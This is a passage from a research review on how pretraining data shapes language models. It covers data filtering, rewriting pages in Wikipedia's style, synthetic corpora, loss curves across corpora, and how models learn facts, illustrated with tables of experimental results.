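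Researchers have carried out parts of this experiment. The mildest version selects the pages that most resemble a source and leaves their text unchanged. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) did this in *DataComp-LM* while building DCLM-Baseline. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish about 200,000 examples of reference text from 200,000 random web pages, based on the words and pairs of neighbouring words in each. They then used it to score a pool of Common Crawl pages, kept the 10% most similar to the reference text, and trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 138 billion tokens.

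They repeated this with different reference texts. OpenHermes 2.5 is a collection of instructions and responses, mostly conversations with GPT-4. In the subreddit r/ExplainLikeImFive, users ask for simple explanations, and Li and colleagues took posts with high scores. Core is the average over 22 tests, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect model 100:

| Reference text for the filter | Core | MMLU (%) |
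|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and r/ExplainLikeImFive | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 | 25.0 |

All four models learned from Common Crawl pages, and the reference text only trained the filters. The winning reference text combines Reddit posts with synthetic instructions, and the comparison has no row for the Reddit posts alone. Its 5.3-point lead over Wikipedia on Core therefore doesn't show that Reddit is the better source.

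Highly rated explanations from one subreddit don't represent Reddit well. They have more in common with the GPT-4 conversations, because both consist of questions and explanatory answers. The filter may have favoured explanatory writing wherever it occurred, which would fit Wettig and colleagues' finding that it triples the share of question-and-answer forums. OpenWebText2 also depends on Reddit, because users' votes there selected its pages, but it came last on Core.

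Selecting pages similar to Wikipedia may not have helped. At the same scale, Li and colleagues trained a model on RefinedWeb, a Common Crawl corpus cleaned with simple rules and stripped of duplicates. That model scored 36.9 on Core, slightly above the 35.7 for the Wikipedia filter. The comparison is approximate because they applied the filters to a reproduction of RefinedWeb and could do little to measure variation between runs.

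*Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) did find a benefit. They trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on selections from Dolma and averaged their scores over 20 tests, again scaled so that guessing scores 0. Choosing text with word patterns like those of Wikipedia and a collection of books raised the average from 5.8 to 7.6. But a filter that used no reference text, and only dropped passages with unusual proportions of common and rare words, raised it from 5.8 to 9.2. Perhaps choosing text similar to Wikipedia helps mainly by removing broken text, which RefinedWeb's rules had already removed from Li and colleagues' data.

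The effect of adding Wikipedia directly also depends on the rest of the corpus. In a test with smaller models, Li and colleagues replaced a third of the web text with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. The Core score rose by 2.2 points when the web text was C4 and fell by 1.2 points when it was DCLM-Baseline.

### Rewording pages in Wikipedia's style

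In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) used Qwen 2.5, a 72-billion-parameter model, to restructure 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, instructing it to preserve the information. They then scored both versions of each page with the FineWeb-Edu filter, which rates pages from 0 to 5. A common rule is to keep pages that score at least 3.

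The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and scores rose in all 26 subject areas that the researchers examined separately. Scores from two related Nvidia filters rose more, by about 0.4. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz say in their summary that the FineWeb-Edu filter would reverse its decision for about 7% of the documents, but their detailed results give 6% for that filter and just over 7% for one of the Nvidia filters.

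They call this a vulnerability, because a poor page can pass the filter if its style is changed. This assumes that rewording leaves a page's educational value unchanged, whereas turning a cluttered web page into clear prose might improve it. But some evidence suggests that the ratings are too generous. The researchers asked human raters to apply the same criteria to 100 of the documents whose scores had changed most. The human ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than those of a large Llama model, and the FineWeb-Edu filter was trained on a similar model's ratings.

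The typical Wikipedia article fails the filter, so the filter doesn't simply detect Wikipedia either. *It's All Training* (2026), a study of synthetic training text, used it to score 100 documents from each of several corpora. Real Wikipedia articles averaged 1.64, which is far below the usual threshold but above the 1.21 average for general web pages, so an encyclopedia article has a better chance of passing than most pages.

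Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did not train a model on the reworded pages, so their experiment tests only the filter. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, did train models on rewritten text. They started with pages that the FineWeb-Edu filter rated 4 or 5 and used a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to rewrite them in different forms. Half of each corpus was rewritten text and half was original pages. Models of 1.2 billion parameters then trained on 21 billion tokens, with these average scores over 12 tests:

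| Form of the rewritten half | Average score |
|---|---|
| No rewriting (original pages only) | 11.82 |
| Wikipedia-style prose | 13.14 |
| Frequently asked questions | 14.45 |
| Question-and-answer pairs | 14.58 |
| Table with a question about it | 14.83 |
| Maths word problem with solution | 15.31 |

Runs with different seeds varied by ±0.16 to ±0.49 points, so Wikipedia-style prose probably did better than the original pages, and a filter that scores it higher may be partly justified. But Wikipedia-style prose did worse than the forms built around questions, and none of the forms was a comment thread.

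The tests may favour some forms over others. With a different rewriting model, the table format raised the score on a reading comprehension test by almost 19 points over DCLM-Baseline, but lowered the score on HellaSwag. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing general quality with "benchmark-format alignment", where training text helps because it looks like the test.

They also rewrote pages with the lowest ratings, 0 or 1, as tutorials. This makes a small version of the four-corpus experiment:

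| Training text | Pages rated 4 or 5 | Pages rated 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original pages only | 11.82 | 8.83 |
| Half originals, half tutorials | 14.30 | 9.63 |

By the formulas above, the choice of pages has an average effect of 3.8 points, and rewriting has an average effect of 1.6. The 1.6 probably understates the effect of form, because half of each rewritten corpus kept its original wording. The 3.8 reflects more than content, because highly rated pages also differ from the others in topic and style. Rewriting added 2.5 points for the good pages and 0.8 for the bad ones, so its effect depends on the pages being rewritten.

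The choice of rewriting model mattered too. Text written by SmolLM2 led to an average score of 16.55 over the same four forms, compared with 14.49 for text written by a Qwen 3 model of the same size. That gap is about as large as the one between Wikipedia-style prose and maths problems. Qwen's text was much more repetitive. For example, 7,619 of 10,000 maths problems began with the label "Problem:".

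### A model trained only on Wikipedia

*It's All Training* comes closer to the thought experiment, because its rewritten corpus starts from Wikipedia. Researchers from the company Pleias and several European universities trained three models of about 600 million parameters with the same design, tokenizer and number of training steps. One learned from English Wikipedia alone, going through its 9 billion tokens about 17 times. Another learned from 130 billion tokens of educational PDF documents, going through them little more than once. The third learned from SYNTH, the rewritten corpus, which contains almost 80 billion tokens written by language models.

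Much of SYNTH is Wikipedia's content rewritten as questions to an assistant, with answers. The dataset draws mainly on 58,698 Wikipedia articles. About 50,000 come from a list of "vital articles" that Wikipedia editors maintain, and the rest cover law, medicine and chemistry. It also draws on 3,727 pages from Wikibooks, mostly about cooking, and 130 other documents. One model wrote roughly 100 questions for each passage, and another answered them with step-by-step reasoning. SYNTH also includes multiple-choice questions, arithmetic, editing tasks and creative writing.

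The Wikipedia and PDF models could not produce valid answers to multiple-choice questions until the researchers post-trained them on about 100,000 conversations and 40,000 practice questions. The SYNTH model had no post-training. Average scores, in percent:

| Training text | 22 multiple-choice tests | 8 open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 26.1 | 10.2 |
| Educational PDFs | 25.1 | 13.5 |
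| SYNTH | 42.2 | 24.3 |

On MMLU, the Wikipedia model scored 24.0% and the PDF model 25.6%, about the same as guessing. This is weak evidence against Wikipedia as training text, because Li and colleagues' models were more than ten times larger, trained on a similar number of tokens, and scored only 24% to 29%. The 16-point gap between the Wikipedia and SYNTH models on the multiple-choice tests is more informative, because English Wikipedia should contain nearly all the articles that SYNTH came from. The Wikipedia model was trained on those facts but mostly could not use them in the tests.

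SYNTH and Wikipedia differ in more than form, so comparing them is not a direct test of form against content. SYNTH concentrates on important articles, while English Wikipedia covers millions of subjects. SYNTH also has about 100 questions per passage, so in two passes through the corpus its model trained on roughly 200 questions and answers about each passage, while the Wikipedia model trained on the same wording 17 times. The models that wrote SYNTH had learned from examples by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far more capable model from Google, so some of Gemini's knowledge and skill may have entered the corpus.

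The researchers did rule out step-by-step reasoning as the full explanation for SYNTH's advantage. When they removed it from SYNTH and trained again, the multiple-choice average barely changed, at 41.8%. The open-ended average fell to 22.0%, still more than twice the Wikipedia model's. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on the selected articles in their original wording, which would have helped to separate the effect of choosing the articles from the effect of rewriting them.

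SYNTH's advantage also depends on how researchers test for it. A 1.2-billion-parameter model that Niklaus and colleagues trained on SYNTH averaged 10.03 on their tests, compared with 13.77 for one trained on DCLM-Baseline and 8.83 for one trained on the lowest-rated web pages. Their models trained on far fewer tokens than those in *It's All Training* and had to continue a text after three worked examples. The tests in *It's All Training* used a chat format, which is much closer to SYNTH's own form.

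The results for facts agree with the prediction that a model's knowledge depends on the content of its training text. The Pleias team also trained a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, on SYNTH and asked it about various subjects. It declined to answer for 20% of subjects from the selected Wikipedia articles, and for 67% of 600 other Wikipedia subjects with similar numbers of readers. When it did answer, 82% of its checkable claims about the selected subjects were correct, compared with 62% for the others. OLMoE, a comparable model trained on web text, declined to answer for only 7% of the other subjects, and 81% of its checkable claims about them were correct.

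## How training text shapes a model's predictions on other text

Training only optimizes a model to predict text like its corpus. Its predictions for other text could also depend on its architecture (how its internal parts fit together) or the training settings. Two models trained on Wikipedia could predict Wikipedia text equally well but make different predictions about how a Reddit thread continues. A short 2023 blog post argues that with enough training, the two models would make the same predictions about the thread.

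### The argument that a model is its dataset

James Betker (2023), in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*, drew on almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI. The post contains no measurements, and its examples are image generators. The argument has four steps:

1. Models approximate their datasets very closely. They learn even incidental patterns, such as which photos people tend to take and which words they commonly write.
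2. With enough parameters and training time, nearly all models trained on the same dataset converge to the same point. Betker had seen image generators with very different designs produce the same images.
3. Architecture and training settings therefore don't determine a model's behaviour: "It's determined by your dataset, nothing else."
4. A name such as "ChatGPT" or "Claude" really refers to a dataset, not to a set of parameters.

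The training objective is a reason to expect a model to approximate text closely only where the corpus covers that kind of text. A model that matched every page of Wikipedia perfectly could still make any prediction about a kind of writing that never appears there.

The claim of convergence depends on "enough" parameters and training time, and real models stop short of that limit. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model, keeping its setup as close as they could to that of an earlier model, Olmo 3. The main change was to three quarters of the layers, where a recurrent design that carries forward a fixed-size summary replaced attention, which looks back at earlier tokens. The hybrid matched Olmo 3's loss on Common Crawl text with 35% fewer training tokens, and its score on the MMLU exam questions with 49% fewer.

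The savings are consistent with Betker's view that architecture is a means of fitting the dataset efficiently. The gap between the two figures is harder to explain on that view. If loss on the corpus determined everything else, the hybrid should have matched Olmo 3's loss and exam score at the same point in training, but it matched the score earlier. By the end of pretraining, it also scored 3.7 points higher than Olmo 3 on maths and 2.5 points lower on code. Merrill and colleagues trained each design only once at this size, so some of these differences could be due to the random seed.

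Other experiments vary the model's design while keeping the corpus fixed. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) used the same 125 billion tokens to train models whose layers contain many small networks, called experts, with only a few active for each token. Adding experts kept lowering the training loss and raising scores on trivia and everyday scenes, but scores on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, rose at first and then fell. Among models with the same training loss, those with more active experts reasoned better. Changing the learning rate or the initial parameter values produced similar differences between models.

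*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differ only in weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training. Some had similar losses but performed differently on later tasks, and in a few cases the model with the lower loss did worse.

All these differences might shrink with larger models and longer training. But then the argument would apply to a limit that nobody has reached, and we could conclude little from it about a particular model. The step about names has another problem, because the rewards that shape ChatGPT and Claude in post-training are not text for a model to imitate.

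### Predicting loss on one text from loss on another

A narrower claim holds up better, namely that two models that reach the same loss on the same corpus will also have similar losses on other text. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this with their collection of over 6,000 saved models. The models they trained themselves had around 400 million parameters and used either Llama, a transformer (the standard design, based on attention), or Mamba, a recurrent design. Each learned from FineWeb-Edu, C4 or The Pile, a collection of web pages, papers, code and other sources from which the researchers left out copyrighted material. They also included public models by other developers.

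They saved each configuration 200 to 800 times, across training, model sizes and seeds, and measured its loss on five corpora and nine tests. On a test, the loss is the model's surprise at the correct answer, given the question. For models trained on a corpus $p$, the losses on two texts $x$ and $y$ followed a shifted power law:

$$L_y \approx K\,(L_x - E_{x|p})^{\kappa} + E_{y|p}$$

$E_{x|p}$ and $E_{y|p}$ are the lowest losses that models trained on $p$ could reach on the two texts, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are numbers fitted to the data. If $\kappa$ is 1, the curve is a straight line, and each time the loss on $x$ falls by 0.1, the loss on $y$ falls by $0.1K$. The curve fits less closely for models early in training.

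The researchers then changed one ingredient at a time and checked whether the new models fell on the old curve. Only a change of corpus moved the curve substantially, and even removing duplicates from The Pile moved it a little. The tokenizer had as minor an effect as the architecture, and the length of text a model sees at once, the learning rate and its schedule had almost none. These are the losses of six models after about 8 billion tokens:

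| Training corpus | Architecture | Loss on The Pile | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Loss on MMLU answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 4.02 | 2.90 | 2.14 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.89 | 2.90 | 2.24 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 2.75 | 3.32 | 4.51 |
| The Pile | Llama | 2.75 | 3.32 | 4.46 |
| C4 | Mamba | 4.13 | 3.31 | 5.04 |
| C4 | Llama | 4.05 | 3.29 | 5.33 |

The models trained on C4 and on The Pile predict FineWeb-Edu text almost equally well, but their losses on The Pile differ by at least 1.3. Replacing Llama with Mamba changes the loss on either corpus by at most 0.13. The training corpus matters most for MMLU answers, which the FineWeb-Edu models predict far better than the others.

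This supports Betker's point that very different architectures get similar results from the same text. Architecture can still matter, because the curves don't show how much training a model needs to reach a given loss. The tests also didn't include maths problems like those in GSM8K, where Nakamura and colleagues found that models with equal loss differed in skill. Mayilvahanan and colleagues point to one exception in earlier work, a method that gradually adds layers to a model during training and changes how its loss relates to its accuracy.

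Because loss is an average, two models with equal losses can also behave differently. They can differ in which words they predict poorly, which answers they rank highest and what tone they write in. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that the architectures may form similar representations but leave this open. All three corpora were also broad collections of mostly English text. A model trained only on Wikipedia or only on Reddit might fall on a curve much further from the others, or on no such curve.

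### Matching the words of a test

The loss curves don't explain why one corpus prepares a model for a particular test better than another does. Kim and colleagues tried a very simple explanation, which is that the better corpus uses the test's words more often. Let $Q(w)$ be the share of the test's words that are $w$, and $P(w)$ the share in the corpus. The word-level cross-entropy between them is

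$$\mathrm{UCE}(Q,P) = -\sum_{w} Q(w)\log_2 P(w) = H(Q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)$$

This measure has the same form as the training loss, but it requires only word counts, not a model. Suppose a word makes up one in 1,000 words of a test. If it is one in 4,000 words of one corpus and one in 16,000 of another, its surprisal is 2 bits higher under the second corpus, which adds 0.002 bits to that corpus's total. The measure ignores word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" count as the same text.

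Kim and colleagues trained models of 400 million, 1.33 billion and 3.36 billion parameters on C4, DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu. At the smallest size they also used OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's WebText. On all ten tests, the corpora with lower cross-entropy produced more accurate models. No corpus was best on every test. At the largest size, models trained on FineWeb-Edu did best on science questions, while those trained on C4, which has the weakest reputation of the three, did best on HellaSwag's everyday scenes and on a test of practical physical knowledge. Nearly all of the tests' words appeared in every corpus, so the corpora differed in how often those words appeared.

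These corpora differ in more than vocabulary, so Kim and colleagues also varied the match within a single corpus. For each document, they calculated how removing it would change the cross-entropy with seven target tests combined. They ranked the documents by this change and kept the best 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of them. They trained models of 1.34 billion parameters on 70 billion tokens from each selection, with three seeds.

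With DCLM-Baseline, accuracy on the target tests rose at every step, by about 14 percentage points for each bit that cross-entropy fell. The filter lowered cross-entropy by only a fraction of a bit, so the total gain was about 4 points. With FineWeb-Edu, the rate was about 8 points per bit. Accuracy had no consistent trend on four tests that the filter had not targeted.

Copies of test questions in the corpora explain little of this. For nine of the study's twelve tests, fewer than 0.3% of questions shared a run of 13 words with any sampled corpus. When the researchers removed the overlapping documents from DCLM-Baseline and trained again, 3.4 of the 4.1 points remained. They could not rule out that copied questions affected the rankings on MMLU and on SciQ, a set of science questions.

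Vocabulary itself may not cause the gain. The filter keeps or drops whole documents, so a selection with more of a test's words also has more of its topics and probably more of its style. The measure also failed to rank corpora on tests of grammar, arithmetic and languages other than English.

### How much of a better corpus is a closer match

If a filter raises accuracy only on the tests it targets, developers who choose a corpus by its test scores may mostly be finding text that resembles the tests. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) does this deliberately, selecting web pages for their similarity to test questions. To avoid training on the answers, the method compares pages with the practice questions that come with most tests, not with the questions used for scoring.

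Aiming at a single test produced very uneven models. The one trained on pages similar to HellaSwag scored 61.5% on HellaSwag and 28.7% on MMLU, not far above guessing. The one trained on pages similar to MMLU scored 50.8% and 53.0%. The researchers then aimed at groups of tests, training models of 7 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens (average scores in percent):

| Selected pages resemble | Ten common tests | 39 other tests |
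|---|---|---|
| No selection | 63.3 | – |
| Reddit explanations and AI-written instructions (DCLM-Baseline) | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| The ten common tests | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| The 39 other tests | 65.0 | 46.4 |

Choosing training pages to match the ten common tests raised the average score on those tests by 3.2 points over unselected pages. Choosing pages to match the 39 other tests raised the same average by 1.7 points, so roughly half of the improvement didn't require matching those ten tests in particular. The share that was general improvement is probably smaller, because the 39 tests are also mostly short questions with short answers. Matching the ten also lowered scores on the 39 by about two points compared with DCLM-Baseline.

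The same method can target a source instead of a test. In shorter training runs, models trained on pages similar to Wikipedia averaged 55.9 on the ten tests, against 56.0 with no selection. Models trained on pages similar to the Reddit explanations and AI-written instructions averaged 60.2. This matches Li and colleagues' results, but again the Reddit text was never tested without the instructions.

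Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, found that filters of this kind don't bring the corpus closer to their reference text. They trained models of 350 million parameters on pages that a classifier picked for their similarity to various reference texts. Stricter filtering generally raised scores on ARC-Easy, a test of school science. But past a certain point it usually made the models worse at predicting the reference text, sometimes worse than a model trained on unfiltered pages.

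The classifier ranks a page by the ratio of its probability under the reference text to its probability under the web as a whole. Suppose one kind of page makes up 10% of the reference text and 10% of the web, while another makes up 1% and 0.01%. The ratios are 1 and 100, so the filter ranks the second kind much higher, even though it makes up far less of the reference text. In one reference set that the researchers examined closely, the passages with the highest ratios were also the most similar to ARC-Easy. When they used ARC-Easy as the reference, stricter filtering improved both the loss and the score. Whether a filter that uses Wikipedia or Reddit as its reference helps may therefore depend on which part of that source it favours and how similar that part is to the test.

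### Loss across Wikipedia, Reddit and other sources

Training a model on one corpus and measuring its loss on many kinds of text is a more direct way to compare sources than test scores. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark for this purpose. It divides text into 546 domains, including 100 popular subreddits and 49 subject areas of Wikipedia. Magnusson and colleagues trained six models of a billion parameters on about 150 billion tokens each, using the same tokenizer and settings but a different corpus for each model. They removed training documents that overlapped with the benchmark's ordinary prose.

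Three of the corpora consisted only of Common Crawl pages. The others, Dolma, The Pile and RedPajama, also contained sources such as Wikipedia, books and academic papers. The models trained only on Common Crawl had higher perplexity overall, though this is partly because most of the benchmark's domains come from other sources. Their results were also erratic. The C4 model had a perplexity of 391,171 on one collection of scientific papers and 14 on another collection of academic papers. Giving each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability would have produced a perplexity of only about 50,000.

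The papers the C4 model failed on contain LaTeX, a typesetting language full of curly brackets. Mansour and Heckel note that cleaning rules for web corpora often drop pages with curly brackets, because these usually indicate computer code. The C4 model was therefore probably trained on very little LaTeX. A model's perplexity on a domain can thus depend more on the text's formatting than on its subject.

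Comparing perplexity on Reddit with perplexity on Wikipedia is risky because short posts give a model little context and tend to get high perplexities, as Magnusson and colleagues found for other social media. Comparing several models on the same text is safer. Mansour and Heckel did this with seven small models, each trained on a different web corpus. On WikiText-103, a set of good Wikipedia articles, the perplexities ranged only from 44.6 to 49.0, a gap of 0.14 bits per token. On Paloma, a more varied collection that includes Reddit, Twitter and code, they ranged from 42.2 to 66.3, a gap of 0.65 bits. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational pages, had the highest perplexity of the seven on Paloma and no clear advantage on WikiText-103, where its perplexity was 45.4.

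An older study trained on Reddit itself. Shuster, Ju and colleagues (2019), in *The Dialogue Dodecathlon*, trained a small model on about 2.2 billion Reddit comments and tested it on Wizard of Wikipedia, a set of conversations in which one speaker draws on Wikipedia passages. These are the perplexities after different kinds of training:

| Training | Perplexity on conversations about Wikipedia |
|---|---|
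| Those conversations only | 40.7 |
| Twitter, then those conversations | 37.3 |
| Reddit only | 15.3 |
| Reddit, then those conversations | 8.7 |

Further training on the conversations lowered the Reddit model's loss by 0.81 bits per token. But training on Reddit alone prepared the model much better than training on the 74,000 conversation messages alone, so a large amount of text from a different source can help more than a small amount from the target source. Much of the improvement from further training probably came from learning to use the Wikipedia passage included in the model's input. When the researchers withheld the passages, perplexity rose from 8.7 to 16.8.

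Shuster and colleagues also adapted BERT, which had been trained on Wikipedia and books, to the same conversations. It scored 14.1, worse than the 8.7 of the model first trained on Reddit. For conversations about Wikipedia, training on conversation may have helped more than training on Wikipedia itself, although BERT's different design makes the comparison uncertain.

A model trained on the other eleven datasets in the study, with no general Reddit comments, had a perplexity of 106.3 on Reddit, compared with 27.8 for the Reddit model. This difference of 1.9 bits per token reflects both the kind and the amount of training text, because leaving out Reddit also removed most of the text.

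### Recognizing a corpus in a model's output

If a model approximates its corpus as closely as Betker says, its writing should reveal which corpus it was trained on. Mansour and Heckel tested this after finding that the corpora are surprisingly easy to tell apart. C4 and FineWeb both come from Common Crawl and were cleaned in similar ways, but two machine learning researchers who had studied examples assigned passages to the right one 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A small trained classifier was right about 88% of the time.

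To find out what the classifier was using, they altered the text and trained it again:

| Version of the text | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 87.4 |
| Reworded sentence by sentence | 83.2 |
| Reworded freely | 79.5 |
| Formatting stripped out | 72.4 |
| Reworded freely, with little formatting | 66.0 |
| Word counts only | 63.5 |

Formatting accounts for much of the difference between the corpora, but some of the difference remains even in the word counts, which is consistent with Kim and colleagues' results.

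They then took three public base models, each trained on a single corpus: RefinedWeb, DCLM-Baseline or FineWeb-Edu. Each model generated 8,192 passages, starting from a single token. A classifier trained only on the original corpora identified the right corpus for 89.2% of the generated passages, compared with 89.8% of real passages, so the models' output retained almost all of what identifies a corpus.

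This is good evidence that the models closely approximate their training text, but some of what they reproduce is trivial, such as DCLM-Baseline's blank lines between sentences. A one-token prompt also shows only how a model writes by default.

Post-training data also leaves recognizable traces in a model's answers. Mansour and Heckel trained a classifier to distinguish the answers of a Qwen 2.5 assistant from those of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and it was right 97.4% of the time. After they trained the Qwen model further on GPT-4o's answers to 30,000 prompts, classification accuracy on new prompts fell to 79.8%.

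## How training text determines which facts a model knows

A model trained without any forum threads can still predict one fairly well, because other conversations resemble it. But if no training text states a person's birth date or gives a way to work it out, the model can only guess. Assuming 200 possible years, 12 months and 28 days per month, there are 67,200 equally likely dates, and the best possible prediction has a surprise of about 16 bits, whatever the model's architecture or training time.

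Some facts are easier than others for a model to infer when its training text doesn't state them. If a company has all its staff in one city, a model that has learned someone's employer can also infer which city they work in. A model may not learn a fact even when the text states it. Whether it does depends on how often the fact appears, how it is worded and what text surrounds it.

### What happens each time a fact appears

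Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, studied how models learn facts that could not have been in their corpus. They continued training partly trained versions of OLMo, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and added a few passages about invented subjects such as the fortieth government of Mars. Some passages appeared once, and others appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart, either word for word or paraphrased.

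Each appearance made the model's probability for the passage's facts jump. The probability then sank again while the model trained on other text. The jump was largest for sentences copied from the passage, smaller for rewordings of them, and smallest for conclusions that combined several sentences. If $R(t)$ is the fraction of the gain that remains $t$ steps after its peak, the loss between two later steps was roughly

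$$R(t_1)-R(t_2)\approx a\,\log\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

where $a$ is a constant fitted to the data. Each doubling of the time since the peak therefore costs about the same fraction of the gain. Word-for-word repetition produced bigger jumps than paraphrases but also faster forgetting, and the two ended up about level.

If a model loses everything it gained from training on a fact before the fact appears again, the gains don't accumulate. Chang and colleagues define the learnability threshold as the longest gap between appearances that still allows gains to accumulate. They estimated it by extending their fitted lines, so its exact value is uncertain, and it probably differs between facts. Such a threshold would explain how a model can train on a rare fact many times and never be able to state it.

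Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, varied the number of appearances directly. They inserted book passages, biographies, Wikipedia passages and test questions into a web corpus between 0 and 256 times each, choosing the number at random so that easy texts would not end up with more copies. They then trained models on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens containing the same insertions. With the same number of copies, the models memorized a text better in the smaller corpus. They could also forget texts that appeared only early in training. (The training objective matters as well: Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, made models memorize more without changing the data.)

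So the number of copies of a fact matters relative to the size of the corpus. If Wikipedia stays the same while the other web text grows fivefold, a model should retain fewer of the facts found only in Wikipedia.

### Frequency and correct answers

Researchers studying real facts usually have to count how often each one appears in an existing corpus. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of trivia questions that had about 10 such documents, and over 55% of those that had about 10,000.

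This correlation doesn't show that more documents cause better answers. Questions about obscure subjects may be harder. Famous subjects also have more text about related matters, which gives a model more to infer from. The counts are also rough. When the researchers read 300 matched documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question. Counting exact phrases instead misses passages that state the fact in other words, as *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) points out.

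To check whether rare questions are harder, Kandpal and colleagues looked at human accuracy, which was highest on the questions with the fewest matching documents. This is only weak evidence, because the people had the relevant text in front of them. For a better test, the researchers trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, then trained another without the documents that matched a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had many matching documents but changed little on those that had few, since the original model already got most of those wrong.

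This is good evidence of a causal effect, but the deletions removed about 30% of C4, including much other information about the same subjects. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps.

*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of the research, reports that larger models perform better on average but still persistently fail on rare knowledge. Frequency also affects later learning. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) examines further training on updated facts and reports that a subject's frequency was the best predictor of whether a model learned the update. Several rare subjects had updates that no model ever learned.

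### Adding and removing the documents about a fact

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, made much smaller changes to the corpus than Kandpal and colleagues did. They used OLMo 2, an open model whose developers published its training text in order, along with copies of the model saved during training. The main experiment had four steps:

1. Choose the facts. The researchers took simple statements, such as "The capital city of France is Paris", and found the saved copy at which the model first got each one right and kept getting it right.
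2. Match documents to them. In the stretch of training just before that copy, they searched for documents that mention both names, here "France" and "Paris".
3. Change the text. To remove a fact, they replaced its documents with unrelated ones, nearly always of exactly the same length. To add a fact, they chose one that the model had learned a stretch later and moved its documents forward into the current stretch.
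4. Train again. They restarted from the copy saved before the stretch, kept everything else the same, and repeated the run five times.

Removing the documents lowered accuracy on the chosen facts, but accuracy stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above what a model would score by always giving the most common answer. Adding documents raised accuracy, but not to 100%, even though the original model had learned all of these facts by the next saved copy. Accuracy on other facts barely changed in either case.

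A fact can survive the removal of its documents for several reasons. The researchers changed only 150 or 500 steps of training, so the model kept whatever it had gained from earlier text. A search for documents that contain both names misses one that calls Paris "the French capital". A model may also combine clues from several documents or from the name itself. For example, one test item is about the location of Mezhdurechensky District, and the name alone suggests Russia. When the researchers removed every document that mentioned either name, which was between 17% and 44% of the text, the model stopped learning the facts altogether. The remaining knowledge had therefore come from text about the same subjects that didn't contain both names.

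Adding documents can fail to teach a model a fact because many of them don't state it. When Nadkarni and colleagues had GPT-5 judge samples of the matched documents, it found enough information for a correct answer in only 10% to 61% of them, depending on the test and the matching method. A few extra exposures may also not be enough to make the right answer more likely than every wrong one, especially since they come earlier in training.

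For exam questions, which often have no pair of names to search for, the researchers ranked documents by shared keywords and swapped the top 1,000 per question. The percentages below are for the 7-billion-parameter model, with separate sets of questions for removing and adding:

| Test | Text unchanged | Documents removed | Text unchanged | Documents added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 84.8 | 46.8 | 13.6 | 53.7 |
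| OpenBookQA | 78.0 | 65.3 | 14.9 | 34.5 |
| SciQ | 80.6 | 50.6 | 11.9 | 59.4 |

The researchers chose the questions in the first two columns because the original model had just learned to answer them, yet when they repeated the same training on the same text, the resulting model got up to 22% of them wrong. They attribute this to small numerical differences in how the processors share the work. Some facts are so close to the borderline that adding or removing a document doesn't determine whether the model learns them.

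### The same fact in different words

How a fact is worded can matter as much as how often it appears. In two 2023 papers from the series *Physics of Language Models*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on biographies of invented people. They then trained the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. When each person had a single biography in fixed wording, the models answered 9.7% of questions correctly. With five differently worded biographies per person and the sentences shuffled, they answered 96.6% correctly, according to the second paper. Models trained on a single wording could memorize a biography without being able to answer questions from it. Mixing questions and answers into pretraining raised accuracy to over 85%, even with one wording.

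Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, used real documents: 36 scientific papers, court opinions and medical case reports that were too recent to be in OLMo 2's corpus. They trained the model further on the originals, on paraphrases, or on versions that another model had rewritten as blog posts, textbook chapters and forum-style questions and answers. Every option had the same number of tokens about the documents. These are the 7-billion-parameter model's scores on multiple-choice questions, in percent:

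| Further training on | Facts stated in the documents | Conclusions from them |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.3 | 41.3 |
| Originals, repeated | 37.2 | 42.1 |
| Originals and paraphrases | 37.5 | 41.7 |
| Originals, paraphrases and rewritten versions | 40.3 | 49.2 |
| Rewritten versions only | 42.3 | 50.9 |

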